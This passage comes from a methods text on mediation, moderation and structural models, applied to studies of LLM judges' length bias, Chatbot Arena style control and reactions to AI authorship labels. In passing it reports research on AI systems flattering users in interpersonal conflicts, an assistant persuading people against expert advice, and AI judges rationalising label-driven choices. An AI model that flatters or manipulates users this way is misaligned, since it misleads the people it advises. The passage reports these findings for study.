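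Dubois and colleagues say that methods for estimating the controlled direct effect inspired their approach. Their approach fixes the difference in length between the two answers at zero, rather than fixing length itself at a particular value, so it assumes that a model's advantage is the same whether both answers run to 50 words or to 500.

The adjustment changed some models' rankings substantially. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The Arena rankings were not adjusted for length at the time. One explanation for the better agreement is that length raised GPT-4 Turbo's ratings more than it raised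 people's.

### Style control for human votes

People who use Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The leaderboard summarizes the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts that A beats B with probability logistic(β_A − β_B). LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds differences in style to the regression:

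Pr(voter prefers A) = logistic[β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

The four z's compare the two answers' length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each z is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token gap count for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500.

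Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, an advantage of one standard deviation in length raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong model from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

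LMSYS describes length as a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues describe it as a mediator. Length is a mediator of the model's effect on the vote, because the model determines how long its answer is. The regression is the same either way, but the meaning of the new score differs. If length were a confounder, adjusting for it would give a better estimate of how much voters prefer one model to another. Because it is a mediator, the new score instead estimates how much they would prefer one model if both wrote in the same style.

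LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the practice to the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The leaderboard, now called Arena, still used style control in 2026, according to Arena's *FAQ*. But the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, Arena also began correcting votes collected during ordinary chats for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left, and for the advantage of models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Correcting for position is less controversial than correcting for length because the side of the screen is not part of the answer.

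Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users took the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but it did not measure this. Slow answers may also have been better because the model had spent more time reasoning. In that case, controlling for loading time would remove some of the benefit of reasoning. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th place.

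### Models that never write equally long answers

Estimating an effect at equal length requires *positivity*, which means each model must have some chance of producing the length that the researcher wants to fix. If one model always writes 800 words and the other always writes 200, no votes compare them at equal length, so the researcher has to extrapolate from the regression. On a leaderboard with many models, the researcher can use other pairs to estimate how voters respond to length, but this helps only if voters value a given model's extra words as much as they value other models'.

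Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a deliberate attack. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The original win rate was 3.7%, appropriately low for mostly useless answers. But the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Penalizing large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first, lowered this to 12.2%.

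The *length-balanced* win rate, a simpler method, did even worse. It averages a model's results on answers longer than the baseline's with its results on shorter ones, weighting the two groups equally. The attack raised it by 40.8 percentage points, because a few excellent answers can dominate a small group.

Researchers can also create the overlap when they collect the answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. It applies this method, AdapAlpaca, to models before and after a kind of preference training that tends to lengthen answers. Training still improved the models' results at similar lengths, but by less than on the original benchmark. The difference between the two gains resembles an eliminated effect. Matching lengths removes the need to extrapolate with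 a regression, but reference answers of different lengths may also differ in quality.

### When length carries information

Longer answers often say more, so the coefficient for length may include the value of information:

```
model → length → preference
model → information → preference
length ← information
```

Suppose a judge gives one point per unit of information and ignores length. Model A's answers contain one more unit of information than B's on average, and each unit makes an answer one unit longer. Within each model, information and everything else that affects length both have a variance of 1. Regressing the score on model and length would then give length a slope of 1/2 and reduce A's estimated advantage from 1 point to 0.5, although fixing length without changing the information would leave the full point.

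LMSYS acknowledges this problem and notes that a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It planned randomized trials of length and formatting. A trial of length would have to change an answer's length without changing its content, which is easier to do by padding the answer than by shortening it.

Hu and colleagues tried something close to this with a GPT-4 judge. Pasting an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers that GPT-4 had padded with broad, unrelated details also lost more often than not. When GPT-4 gave more detail without other restrictions, it won more often. They conclude that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information. But they measured information by how unpredictable the text was given the instruction, and a surprising falsehood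 can be as unpredictable as a useful fact. Repeating an answer also makes it annoying to read, so the experiment doesn't rule out a preference for length in well-written text.

The test with concise and detailed prompts is similarly ambiguous. After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo still did about 8 points worse when it was prompted to be concise. Either the regression removed too little of the length bias, or the concise answers left out useful content.

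People sometimes reward length for its own sake, as in Steyvers and colleagues' study of confidence in AI answers, but preferences about length vary with the task and the judge. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that people who discussed academic life on Reddit tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favored longer, more formal ones. Adjusting ratings with a single coefficient for length would penalize detail where readers want it and remove too little of the length bias where they don't.

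Developers need to know how much they can shorten an answer before it gets worse. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two models with a bonus for brevity that went only to answers already scoring above average for quality. Output was about 30% shorter than with training on quality alone, but the models kept 98% and 102% of the average gain in benchmark scores. Two earlier methods, which mixed length into the quality reward, kept only 68% to 76% at similar lengths. Much of the extra text was therefore unnecessary for scoring well on these benchmarks, some of which again used a language model as judge. Length also included the models' reasoning, so the text a user would read was not necessarily shorter.

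## Moderation, or changing when a belief should matter

A researcher can settle a belief, as a fact-check note does for accuracy, or leave the belief alone and change whether it should matter. Suppose the AI label lowers ratings because readers think less care went into the text. The label should then lower ratings a lot for an apology, where care counts, and only a little for a bus timetable, where readers just want the right times. The kind of text would be a *moderator*, a variable that changes the size of an effect.

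Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005) call this a *moderation-of-process* design in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, and recommend it when a psychological process is easy to manipulate but hard to measure. Raters don't have to report the belief, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate the slope from belief to rating, an estimate that leniency and halo effects can distort.

### What the inference requires

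Their example is a 1974 experiment by Zanna and Joel Cooper on cognitive dissonance. According to that theory, people who act against their own opinions feel unpleasantly tense and change their opinions to relieve the tension. Zanna and Cooper had people write an essay against their own views and gave them either a lot of choice about writing it or very little. Everyone also took a placebo pill. The researchers told some people that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it had no side effects.

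Among people who expected no side effects, those with a lot of choice moved toward the essay's position and the others did not. This difference disappeared among people who expected the pill to make them tense, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt. People with a lot of choice who expected to feel relaxed changed their opinions even more than usual. The experiment therefore supported the idea that tension caused the change, although nobody measured tension.

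Applied to an AI label, the argument has three premises:

1. The added factor makes the belief irrelevant to the rating, or settles it.
2. The added factor doesn't change the label's effect in any other way.
3. The label's effect shrinks when the factor is present.

If all three premises are true, the belief mediated part of the label's effect. An experiment can test the third premise directly. The first usually needs separate evidence, which Zanna and Cooper had from earlier studies of how information about pills changes the way people interpret their own tension. To support the second, the researcher has to rule out other explanations.

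The regression slopes show why the second premise matters. Without the added factor, and assuming that label and belief don't interact, the label's effect is ab + c′. If the factor settles the belief, the label can no longer change it, so a becomes zero. If the factor makes the belief irrelevant, b becomes zero. Either way the product disappears and only a direct effect, c\*, is left:

Shrinkage = (ab + c′) − c\* = ab + (c′ − c\*)

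The shrinkage equals the indirect effect only if c\* equals c′. In the invented study, the penalty would shrink from −0.6 to −0.2 if the factor removed an indirect effect of −0.4 through care, but also if care had no influence and the factor removed some other effect of −0.4.

The timetable could easily do the latter. Readers look for neither sincerity nor care in a timetable, and they may trust a machine more than a person to copy times correctly. Nearly everyone might also give a correct timetable the top mark, which would leave the label little room to change the ratings.

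Moderation also takes many more raters to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, a study needs about 170 raters for an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of −0.6, but about 1,500 for the same chance of detecting a fall in that penalty from −0.6 to −0.2. Some researchers report a significant penalty in one condition and an insignificant one in the other, but two such estimates can be nearly equal, so showing moderation requires a test of the difference between them.

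### Medical AI and the unique patient

Researchers can make the second premise more credible by using several moderators with different side effects. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, did this to explain why people prefer medical care from a person to care from an equally competent AI. They proposed *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about a patient. One of their studies found support for this in an ordinary mediation analysis. Three others changed the situation so that the worry should fade, and in each the resistance to AI disappeared:

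| Change | Why the worry should fade | What else might change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's care is described as personalized | The AI takes account of the individual | The AI may sound more advanced |
| The patient is someone else | People worry less that an AI will overlook another person's uniqueness | All risks may matter less |
| The AI only supports a doctor's decision | The doctor can take account of the individual | The doctor can take responsibility |

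The side effects in the last column differ, so none of them can explain all three results, but a general fear of mistakes could. Personalized care may seem less likely to go wrong, a mistake matters less to someone who isn't the patient, and a doctor can catch mistakes. Describing the AI and the human provider as equally competent makes this explanation less likely, but people may not believe the description.

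People who thought of themselves as more unique also resisted medical AI more. This fits the explanation, but researchers can't randomize how unique people feel, and those who feel unique may also be warier of standardized care from human doctors.

A later commentary pointed out that people in these experiments clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had claimed only that people resist AI when all else is equal. On this view, resistance is one consideration among several, and better performance can outweigh it.

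More recent evidence mainly concerns the doctor's role. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that US adults were more likely to trust and choose medical AI when it performed better, when a clinician was present and when its data were representative. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) puts the increase from a clinician's presence at 18.4% and reports that accuracy mattered most. These results support the idea that oversight makes AI care more acceptable. They do not confirm that individual attention is the reason, because a clinician can also reassure patients about errors.

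### Thanks, apologies, boasts and blame

Testing a moderator can also show that a label lowers a belief only in some cases. Earlier studies had found that people think less well of someone whose greeting or apology carries an AI label. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked whether readers take the label as evidence that the sender is cold, or just learn less about the sender from the message. Both explanations predict that a label on an apology will make the sender seem less warm. A label on a boast should also lower perceived warmth if readers hold it against the sender, but if it makes the message less informative, the boaster should seem no colder, and possibly warmer.

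In their second study, 280 people imagined organizing a neighborhood fair with a friend called John. They then read a message in which he thanked them, apologized, boasted or blamed them. About half also saw a note saying that AI had helped write parts of the message. Everyone rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Message | No label | AI label | Difference (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
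| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 (−1.5 to −0.7) |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 (−0.3 to +0.8) |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 (−0.4 to +0.6) |

The label's effect differed significantly between messages, so a uniform penalty cannot explain the results. Unlabeled boasts and blame scored 4.08, so a lack of room at the bottom of the scale cannot explain the results either. The label lowered John's perceived competence from 4.70 to 4.09 on average, and this effect did not differ significantly between messages. The label may therefore simply lower the belief that John is competent.

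Khadpe and colleagues' first study, with 119 people, measured how informative a message is about the sender's warmth. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate as John did, using a nine-point scale. Dividing the warm person's rating by the sum of both ratings gives a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the message doesn't help distinguish warm people from cold ones. An apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. Blame averaged 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, but the change for blame was not significant.

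Bayes' rule shows how the same label could then move a belief in opposite directions. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that John is warm, or odds of 4 to 1. Treating the average scores as probabilities, an unlabeled apology is 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as likely to come from a warm person as from a cold one, so it raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. Unlabeled blame multiplies the odds by 0.39/0.61 = 0.64, which lowers the probability to 72%. With the AI label, neither message changes the odds, so the reader stays at 80%. Compared with no label, the AI label therefore lowers the reader's belief that John is warm by 12 percentage points when he apologizes and raises it by 8 when he blames.

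In a mediation analysis, the slope a from the label to perceived warmth would be negative for apologies and positive for blame, and averaging over messages would hide this difference. The remedy would also differ, because a sender would need to give better evidence of feeling, such as signs of having struggled over the words, and not just dispel a bad impression.

The evidence for the positive half of this account is weak. The label raised John's warmth by an average of 0.19 points across boasts and blame, with an interval of about −0.2 to +0.5. If there was no rise, a different explanation would fit equally well. People may want personal effort in thanks and apologies and resent a shortcut, but not care how much effort went into a boast.

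The label could also cause a smaller general penalty, in addition to the loss of information. With the label, the gap in warmth between the two kind messages and the two unkind ones shrank from 1.63 points to 0.49, a fall of about 70%. If readers would have rated John at about 4.3 without any message, the loss of information alone accounts for all the labeled ratings. But the scenario describes him as a close friend, so readers might have rated him higher. If they would have rated him at 5, the same 70% loss would predict labeled ratings about half a point higher than the actual ones, and a general penalty could account for the difference. Having a group rate John without reading a message would distinguish these cases.

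### Flattering advice from a person or an AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, independently varied the stated source of advice and its content. In their study 2b, 801 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each person read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or criticized them. The researchers told participants that the reply came from either a person or an AI, although an AI had written every reply. Participants then wrote to the other party in the conflict and rated their own conduct and the advice on seven-point scales.

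| Rating | Flattering instead of critical advice | Human instead of AI label |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +1.55 | not significant |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.04 | not significant |
| Quality of the advice | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.96 | +0.67 |

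*The regression also included the interaction, so each figure may apply to one reference group and not to everyone.*

The AI label made people trust the advice less and rate it lower, but it had no detectable effect on what they concluded about themselves. These results therefore provide no evidence that a label protects users against flattery, although the lower ratings alone might suggest that it does.

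If flattery convinces people because they trust the adviser, a label that reduces trust should weaken its effect. Flattering advice would make people feel less right under the AI label than under the human label, while critical advice would make them feel more right, because they would discount the criticism too. These changes would largely cancel out in the label's average effect, so it is more informative to compare the gap in how right flattered and criticized people felt under each label. That gap was not significantly smaller under the AI label.

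The published intervals imply that this test has a margin of error of at least about half a point, roughly a third of flattery's effect, so the label could have weakened that effect by a quarter without the study detecting it. The second premise is also uncertain here, because people may trust an AI less but consider it more impartial, and these beliefs could offset each other. Still, the result makes it unlikely that general trust in the adviser accounts for most of flattery's effect.

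### A moderator measured after the treatment

Cheng and colleagues also asked how objective the adviser seemed. Flattery had a larger effect on both judgments among people who considered the adviser more objective, with interaction coefficients of 0.72 for feeling right and −0.52 for willingness to repair. The researchers treat perceived objectivity as a moderator of flattery's effect.

But people judged the adviser's objectivity after reading the advice, and they may find advice objective when it matches what they already think. If so, comparing only those who call the adviser objective would compare flattered people who already felt they were right with criticized people who already felt they were wrong.

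Suppose half of the participants start at 5 on the scale of how right they think they are, and half start at 3. Flattery raises everyone's answer by 0.75 and criticism lowers it by 0.75, so the true effect of flattery compared with criticism is 1.5 points for each person. Of those whose view matches the advice, 80% call the adviser objective, compared with 20% of the others. Perceived objectivity doesn't affect anyone's answer.

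| How the adviser seems | Mean after flattery | Mean after criticism | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 5.35 | 2.65 | 2.70 |
| Not objective | 4.15 | 3.85 | 0.30 |

The apparent effect is nine times as large among people who find the adviser objective. Comparing the average perception of objectivity between the two groups would not reveal the problem, because half of each group calls the adviser objective.

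Measuring participants' initial opinion of their conduct would help, but other differences could still produce the same pattern. It would be safer to ask people how objective they consider AI and human advisers in general before they read any advice. People who expect objectivity may still differ in other ways, so a researcher could test whether this belief itself strengthens the effect of flattery by randomly describing the adviser as impartial or partisan. This carries the usual risk that the description also changes other beliefs.

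### Real and stated authorship

Most experiments on AI labels use text from only one kind of author, so they cannot show whether the penalty depends on who really wrote it. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) varied real and stated authorship independently. It used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each rater scored five pieces on five-point scales for overall quality and three kinds of empathy: *cognitive* (recognizing someone's feelings), *emotional* (sharing them) and *motivational* (wanting to help).

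In both experiments, raters preferred GPT-4's advice to human advice, whichever label it carried. In the second, with 500 raters, they rated its quality 4.05 on average, against 3.46 for human advice. The AI label lowered quality ratings from 3.91 to 3.60 and emotional empathy ratings from 3.41 to 3.08. In the first experiment, with 641 raters, no label effect met the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.01. One reason may be that the second experiment repeated the label on every page and added an icon.

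Neither experiment found a significant interaction between real and stated authorship at that threshold. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI label works by making readers notice signs of machine writing, since such signs should be more common in GPT-4's texts. But the experiments could not test this idea well, because Festor and colleagues had chosen the 50 texts of each kind that earlier readers thought most human, which probably removed many of the signs.

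As in Todasco and Cesare's study, excluding people who misremembered the stated authorship may have made the groups less comparable. The first experiment dropped 288 of 931 people for this reason. It kept 268 people with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with no label. If the groups were about equal at the start, roughly 86%, 70% and 50% remained. In the second experiment, about 80% of each group remained, so its comparison of labels is more reliable.

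In health advice, too, the content can matter as well as the source. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which people rated intuitive advice as more credible than counterintuitive advice (3.46 versus 3.12 across human and AI sources). The gap was wider when the medical stakes were higher. People trusted the human nurse more but did not dismiss the AI sources.

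### Labels that change the standard

A label might also change which features readers count as good. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, looked for this effect in judgments of literary style. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. For every pair, readers chose the passage that better matched the named style. Some readers saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones.

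| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

*Share of choices in favor of GPT-4's version.*

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' by 34.3. The human label also named Queneau, so people may have responded partly to a famous author's name. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and found a similar bias, but only among AI models.

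The AI models also explained their choices, and their explanations often reversed when the labels were swapped. In the Cockney pair, Queneau's translator spelled the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly added slang. Models praised the phonetic spelling as a commitment to the dialect when the labels were correct, but called the same passage caricatured or nearly incomprehensible when the labels were swapped. With the swap, the share choosing GPT-4's version rose from 23% to 90%.

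If these explanations are accurate, the label changes a feature's effect on the judgment from positive to negative. Label and feature would then interact, and a researcher who estimated one slope for phonetic spelling across both labels could find almost no effect. But a model may choose first and then produce reasons to fit, and Haverals and Martin leave open whether the explanations reflect what caused the choices. The people in the study gave no reasons, so there is no direct evidence that labels reversed their standards.

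People's choices hint at when a label matters. If readers rely on labels when standards are vague, a rule they can check should weaken the label's influence. A lipogram has such a rule, since it must avoid a chosen letter, here "e". GPT-4's version contained nine e's. Under correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose it, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as human, the reverse of the usual bias. AI models chose it more often under the human label, 64% of the time compared with 29% under correct labels.

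A rough 95% interval for the change among people runs from −42 to +1 percentage points, and with 30 styles and about 30 readers per condition for each style, some large swings will occur by chance. A stronger test would randomize the standard, asking readers to judge the same passages either for how well they follow a stated rule or for how creative they are. If the label works by filling in for a missing standard, its effect should be smaller when readers judge by the rule. To test whether labels reverse the value of a feature, a researcher could write a version of each passage with heavy phonetic spelling and one with light, randomize the spelling and the label independently, and compare the effect of spelling under the two labels.

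## Structural models of what raters believe

An AI label may change what raters believe, how much a belief affects their ratings, or both. In a structural model, researchers write each such claim as an equation for how a variable depends on its causes. The two regressions in a mediation analysis form a small structural model if their slopes are causal effects. Psychologists fit larger models to questionnaire answers, which they treat as imperfect measures of beliefs. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people want, use a different kind of model to try to infer what a rater values from what the rater believes an AI did.

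### A belief measured with several questions

Psychologists call their version a *structural equation model*. It contains *latent variables*, which nobody observes directly and which researchers infer from several answers. The measurement part connects the latent variables to the answers, and the causal part connects them to each other, the treatment and the outcome. Write C for a rater's actual belief about care, and M₁, M₂ and M₃ for her answers to three questions about it:

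Measurement part: Mⱼ = kⱼ + λⱼC + eⱼ

Causal part: C = i₁ + aT + u₁ and Y = i₂ + c′T + bC + u₂

The *loading* λⱼ is how much answer j rises when the belief rises by one point, and eⱼ is random error, such as a slip or a hasty reading of the question.

Random error in a measured belief shrinks the belief's estimated effect. Suppose that the raters in the invented study answer three equally good questions about care. Among raters who saw the same label, each answer has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with quality. Any two answers about care have a covariance of 1.6. If the answers have nothing in common except the belief, the belief itself has a variance of 1.6, and the remaining 0.4 is error. Averaging three answers cuts the error variance to 0.4/3 = 0.13, and the structural equation model removes it by dividing by 1.6:

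| Measure of care | Slope b | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1/2 = 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Average of three answers | 1/1.73 = 0.58 | −0.46 | −0.14 |
| Latent variable | 1/1.6 = 0.625 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

The label's effect on care, a, is −0.8 in every row because random error in the answers makes that estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The correction helps only against random error. If leniency accounts for the whole slope, the true indirect effect is zero, and the correction moves the estimate further from zero, from −0.40 to −0.50. A habit of agreeing with every statement causes a similar problem. It makes the three answers about care correlate, so the model's estimate of the belief includes the habit.

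The correction for measurement error is usually small when the questionnaire is good. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for emotional trust and 0.86 for trust in an AI's competence. If alpha is taken as the share of variance that isn't error, a simple regression on the averaged answers would understate the effect of emotional trust by about 6% and the effect of trust in competence by about 14%.

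A structural equation model implies a covariance for every pair of answers, and researchers judge the model's *fit* by comparing these with the observed covariances. One common index, the CFI, compares the model with one in which all the answers are unrelated. A perfect CFI is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. Another index, the RMSEA, measures misfit relative to the number of restrictions in the model, and values up to about 0.05 or 0.06 count as good. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals’ trust in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a CFI of 0.995 and an RMSEA of 0.046 for its six-question scale, which separates two kinds of trust.

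Poor fit can rule out a model. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) compared two models of answers from 479 people. The first explained every answer by a single general trust, and the second by three kinds of trust, based on an AI's performance, its relationship with the user and its transparency. The second model fitted much better, so the answers don't reflect a single attitude. However, its RMSEA of 0.082 under one method was only borderline.

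A model can fit the data well even if its questions don't measure what their labels suggest. One question about transparency-based trust was whether people would trust AI tools more if the tools could explain how they work. Someone who doesn't trust AI at all could still agree.

### A survey model of trust in chatbots

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, used a structural equation model to explain why people turn to language models for emotional support. They surveyed 1,343 users in the United States, the United Kingdom and five other European countries. Their model has three layers:

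```
perceived humanlikeness, personalization, privacy, bias → trust    → frequency of use
perceived humanlikeness, personalization, privacy, bias → benefits → frequency of use
```

The researchers had planned to treat human likeness and two kinds of empathy as three separate perceptions, but the answers did not separate that way, so they merged the three into one variable called humanlikeness. Humanlikeness, personalization and privacy predicted more trust, and perceived bias predicted less. Trust mattered for use among more educated and higher-income people. Older people and those of lower socioeconomic status seemed to rely instead on practical benefits, such as support at any hour.

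The measurement model had a CFI of 0.940 and an RMSEA of 0.048. These figures support how the team grouped the questions, but they aren't evidence that any latent variable affects another, because a measurement model normally lets all the latent variables correlate freely.

The team could test one claim in the causal part, that people with the same trust and the same perceived benefits use the chatbot equally often, however private they think it is. This should be true if perceptions of the chatbot affect use only through trust and benefits. But it should also be true if frequent use leads people to trust the chatbot and see benefits in it, and they then conclude that it must be private, personal and unbiased. Reversing all the arrows between the layers leaves the fit exactly the same, as long as trust and benefits can also be related for other reasons.

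Surveying only current users can also create a correlation between trust and perceived benefits that doesn't hold in the wider population. Someone who distrusts chatbots but still uses one for emotional support probably sees large benefits in it, or she would have stopped. If some groups give up on chatbots more readily than others, the correlation will differ between groups too.

One experiment gives reason for caution about the arrow from personalization to trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier in an invented city. Participants then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. A random half got explanations tailored to their work, studies or hobbies, and the researchers also randomized whether the assistant was warm or neutral.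 People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded by it. Yet neither tailoring nor warmth had a detectable indirect effect through trust, and the neutral assistant without tailoring was the most persuasive. So trust can predict an outcome even when a feature meant to raise trust has no detectable effect on the outcome through trust. The survey's arrow could still be right, because advice about flood barriers is very different from emotional support.

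### Two models with the same perfect fit

The simplest mediation model with a direct path always fits perfectly. Its three variables have three variances and three covariances, and the model has six unknowns to match them: the slopes a, b and c′, the variance of T, and the variances of the two errors. It can therefore reproduce any observed variances and covariances exactly, and so can the model with M and Y exchanged.

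Cintron and Thoemmes, in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, give an example in which the correlations are 0.10 between T and M, 0.74 between T and Y, and 0.47 between M and Y. They assume that the first model in this table is true:

| | T → M → Y, plus T → Y | T → Y → M, plus T → M |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Direct effect | 0.70 | −0.55 |
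| Fit | perfect | perfect |

*All effects are in standard deviations.*

A researcher who preferred the model with the larger indirect effect would choose the wrong one. Cintron and Thoemmes note that reviewers still sometimes ask for this comparison. Kim and colleagues' swapped analysis can't show which order is correct either.

Two causal diagrams are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same *conditional independences*, meaning that the same variables are unrelated once others are held constant. In linear models with normally distributed errors, equivalent diagrams also fit equally well. Without hidden common causes, the mediation model is one of six equivalent diagrams, one for each order of the three variables. If hidden common causes can replace arrows, there are 25 equivalent diagrams, and if they can also accompany arrows, there are 109.

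Randomizing the label rules out all but five of the 109 models. In all five, the label affects both the belief and the rating. They differ only in whether the belief and the rating are connected by an arrow in one direction or the other, by a hidden common cause, or by a hidden common cause and an arrow in either direction. Methods that use non-normal errors can sometimes find the arrow's direction, but they need further assumptions.

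### What conditional independence can rule out

A structural model becomes testable when it omits an arrow between two variables. Suppose an AI label lowers quality ratings only by making raters think less care went into the output, and nothing confounds perceived care and quality ratings. Then the label should not predict quality ratings among raters who perceive the same amount of care. If it does, at least one of those two assumptions is wrong.

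When the label is assigned at random, passing this test is also informative, because a halo effect or a hidden common cause would normally leave some relation between label and rating among raters with the same belief, unless two influences cancelled exactly. Laghaie and Otter's test of full mediation relies on this logic. But the test requires an accurate measure of the belief. In the example with three questions about care, half of the direct effect estimated from one answer came from measurement error. In a large enough study, such error alone could lead the test to reject full mediation.

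Most labels probably affect ratings in more than one way, so researchers need another source of testable predictions. One option is to add a second random treatment that acts only on the belief. Suppose that, whatever the label, a random half of the raters read that the author spent three hours on the text, and that this statement affects quality ratings only through perceived care:

| What connects belief and rating | Statement predicts rating | Statement predicts rating among raters with the same label and belief |
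|---|---|---|
| Belief → rating | yes | no |
| Belief → rating, plus a common cause | yes | yes |
| Rating → belief | no | yes |
| Common cause only | no | yes |
| Rating → belief, plus a common cause | no | yes |

The last column follows from comparing raters who report seeing the same amount of care in the text. Those who didn't read about the three hours must have had another reason to see care, such as leniency, and that reason may also raise their ratings. We can therefore use the statement about the three hours to tell whether the belief affects the rating at all, and whether something also confounds the two. We can't use it to distinguish a halo effect from a hidden common cause.

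Checking each independence the model implies separately is more useful than relying on one overall fit index, because a failed check shows which arrow is missing. Researchers should also state the assumption that lets them interpret a slope as an effect, so that readers can dispute it. For example, they could write, "This is the effect of perceived care on quality if leniency, mood and skill are their only common causes." Devoting a whole study to one arrow is often better than estimating a dozen at once.

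### Reversing the order in a study of AI companions

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared different orders for the stages of AI companionship, using a survey of 303 people who used the companion apps Replika or Character.ai. It proposed that people first form an idea of the companion, for example that it can think and act, and then feel as if they have a relationship with it, which leads them to engage with it and confide in it, and finally to become attached or dependent. Each stage had several measures, which gave 840 possible chains. After correction for the number of tests, the serial indirect effect was significant in every chain except those that included how positive or negative people's disclosures were.

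The researchers then swapped the two middle stages. About half of the significant chains lost significance, which they read as partial support for their original order. But an indirect effect can shrink because of how large the slopes are, whichever order is correct. An invented example makes this clear. Suppose engagement really comes before the feeling of a relationship:

Engagement = 0.2 × perceived agency + error

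Relationship = 0.5 × perceived agency + 0.5 × engagement + error

Dependence = 0.1 × relationship + 0.6 × engagement + error

The errors are independent and have a variance of 1. In the correct order, the effect along the whole chain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. A researcher who wrongly puts the relationship first estimates 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.14, which is 14 times as large, and in a survey of 303 people this could easily be the only significant chain. With all the arrows included, both orders fit the data equally well.

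Hwang and colleagues also found that fit became much worse when they dropped either middle stage, and concluded that both stages were necessary. But the fit could equally have worsened because the dropped stage shares causes with the other variables.

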